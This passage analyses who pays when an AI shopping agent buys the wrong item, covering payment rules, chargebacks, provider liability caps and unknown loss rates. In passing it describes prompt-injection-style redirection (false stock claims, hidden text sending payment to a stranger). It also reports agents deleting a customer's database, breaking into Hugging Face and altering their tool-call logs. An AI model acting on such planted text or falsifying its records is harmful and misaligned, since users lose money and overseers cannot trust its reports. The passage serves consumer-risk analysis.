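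Under both sets of rules, a record that somebody used a card or payment app does not necessarily prove the payer authorised the payment. A valid AP2 mandate would be stronger evidence than an ordinary card record, because it contains the limits or the order the user approved. A payment outside those limits would be easier to challenge than the $118 order, which was within them.

A less familiar rule allows refunds of some payments that the payer did authorise. It covers payments initiated by or through the merchant, including card payments, if the payer did not approve an exact amount and was charged more than they could reasonably have expected. The payer has eight weeks to ask for a refund.

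This rule could matter for purchases made while the user is away, since an open mandate sets a ceiling instead of an exact price. In the camera demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, the user wanted to pay $50 but was misled into approving an $80 ceiling. That user could argue that the $80 charge was unexpected. The bank could reply that the agent's closed mandate stated the exact amount, or that the user had seen the $80 ceiling. Someone who set a $120 limit for shoes would have a much weaker case against a charge of $118.

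Consumer law may offer an easier remedy. Buyers in the UK and EU can usually cancel an online order within 14 days of receiving the goods, without giving a reason. The user could return the $118 shoes, perhaps paying the postage, and buy the $95 pair. The right does not cover hotel stays on fixed dates or passenger transport, so it would not help if the agent booked the wrong weekend. US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, although many shops accept returns.

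UK credit card users may also have a claim against the card issuer if the seller misrepresented the goods or broke the contract. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 limits this right to items that cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, so the shoes would be too cheap to qualify. For a more expensive purchase, a court might have to decide whether a false statement that only the agent read counts as a misrepresentation to the user.

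#### Who is likely to pay

The table applies these rules to one card purchase. It describes the likely position, not settled law.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss | Best route to a refund |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used the card without permission | The card issuer or merchant, apart from any share the law leaves with the user | Report an unauthorised payment |
| The order said size 10 and the merchant sent size 8 | The merchant | Ask the merchant, then dispute the charge |
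| The agent ordered size 8 by mistake | The user, unless the agent's provider compensates them | Return the shoes |
| A false stock claim led to the $118 pair | The user, unless they discover and prove the deception | Return the shoes or complain about the seller |
| Hidden text made the agent pay a stranger | Unclear | Report an unauthorised payment at once |

### What card companies and agent providers cover

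Card networks have their own procedure for reversing payments, called a chargeback. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that do not match their description. None of these applies when an honest merchant ships what the agent ordered. If the card issuer accepted a fraud claim anyway, the merchant could lose the money for a mistake it had no part in. InfoCom lists such chargebacks among merchants' worries.

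Kiplinger, a personal finance publication, says that using an agent is like handing somebody a credit card, and that the bank treats a wrong purchase as authorised because the cardholder gave permission. It says American Express is the only credit card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect purchases by AI. The article does not explain which agents or mistakes qualify, or whether payouts are capped, so cardholders should check the company's terms before relying on it.

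The article's main source is Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag and argues that agents should verify users again before a purchase. That would help against a thief who had taken over an account, but not against a redirected purchase. The advice to give the agent a separate account with a small balance is more useful here, because it limits the loss whatever the cause.

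The company behind the agent may owe little. Hua and colleagues cite OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025, both of which cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. If a factory paid $200 a month for an agent that bought the wrong $40,000 pump, the cap would be $2,400, so even a successful claim might recover only 6% of the price. These terms are for businesses, and consumer protection law may prevent a company from limiting its liability to ordinary users in the same way.

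Some users depend on a company's goodwill for compensation. Hua and colleagues give the example of Replit's coding agent, which deleted a customer's database. Replit's chief executive then publicly promised a refund.

The provider's log may not settle a claim either. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It found that the agents had altered the results of their tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

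### Why nobody knows the loss rate

No public count of disputes over purchases by AI agents appears to exist. The incident databases depend largely on press coverage, so small losses, such as overpaying by $23 for shoes, are unlikely to appear in them.

Calculating a loss rate would also require the number of purchases that agents make, which surveys indicate only roughly. In research cited by PYMNTS, half of Americans said they had made a retail purchase with help from AI, but only 24% were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. The first figure would include people who asked a chatbot for advice and then bought the product themselves.

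The Payments Association surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at UK online retailers for its report *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Many believed that agents were already buying from their sites, but the report describes liability as unresolved. John Lewis, a British retailer, said 2.5% of searches came from AI agents in September 2026, up from 0.3% a year earlier, according to The Straits Times. This figure counts searches rather than purchases, so it measures interest more than exposure to loss.

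Even with a complete count of purchases, many redirected ones could not be identified from payment records. The card issuer sees a merchant, a date and an amount, and none of these would look unusual for the $118 shoes. A user who never learns about the $95 pair has no reason to complain.

Card issuers' statistics could greatly understate how often attackers redirect agents' purchases. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents make 100,000 purchases and attackers redirect 1% of them, or 1,000. If users notice and dispute 5% of those, the card issuer receives 50 complaints. If it records an agent's involvement in one in five of them, its statistics contain 10 cases. Dividing 10 by 100,000 gives a rate of 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate.

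Counts of agent errors and fraud can also be too high. A customer who regrets a purchase could blame the agent, and an issuer could record an agent's ordinary mistake as fraud. The banks' proposal to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction would make disputes easier to count. To find redirected purchases that nobody disputes, researchers would have to compare a sample of orders with the offers available when the agent chose.
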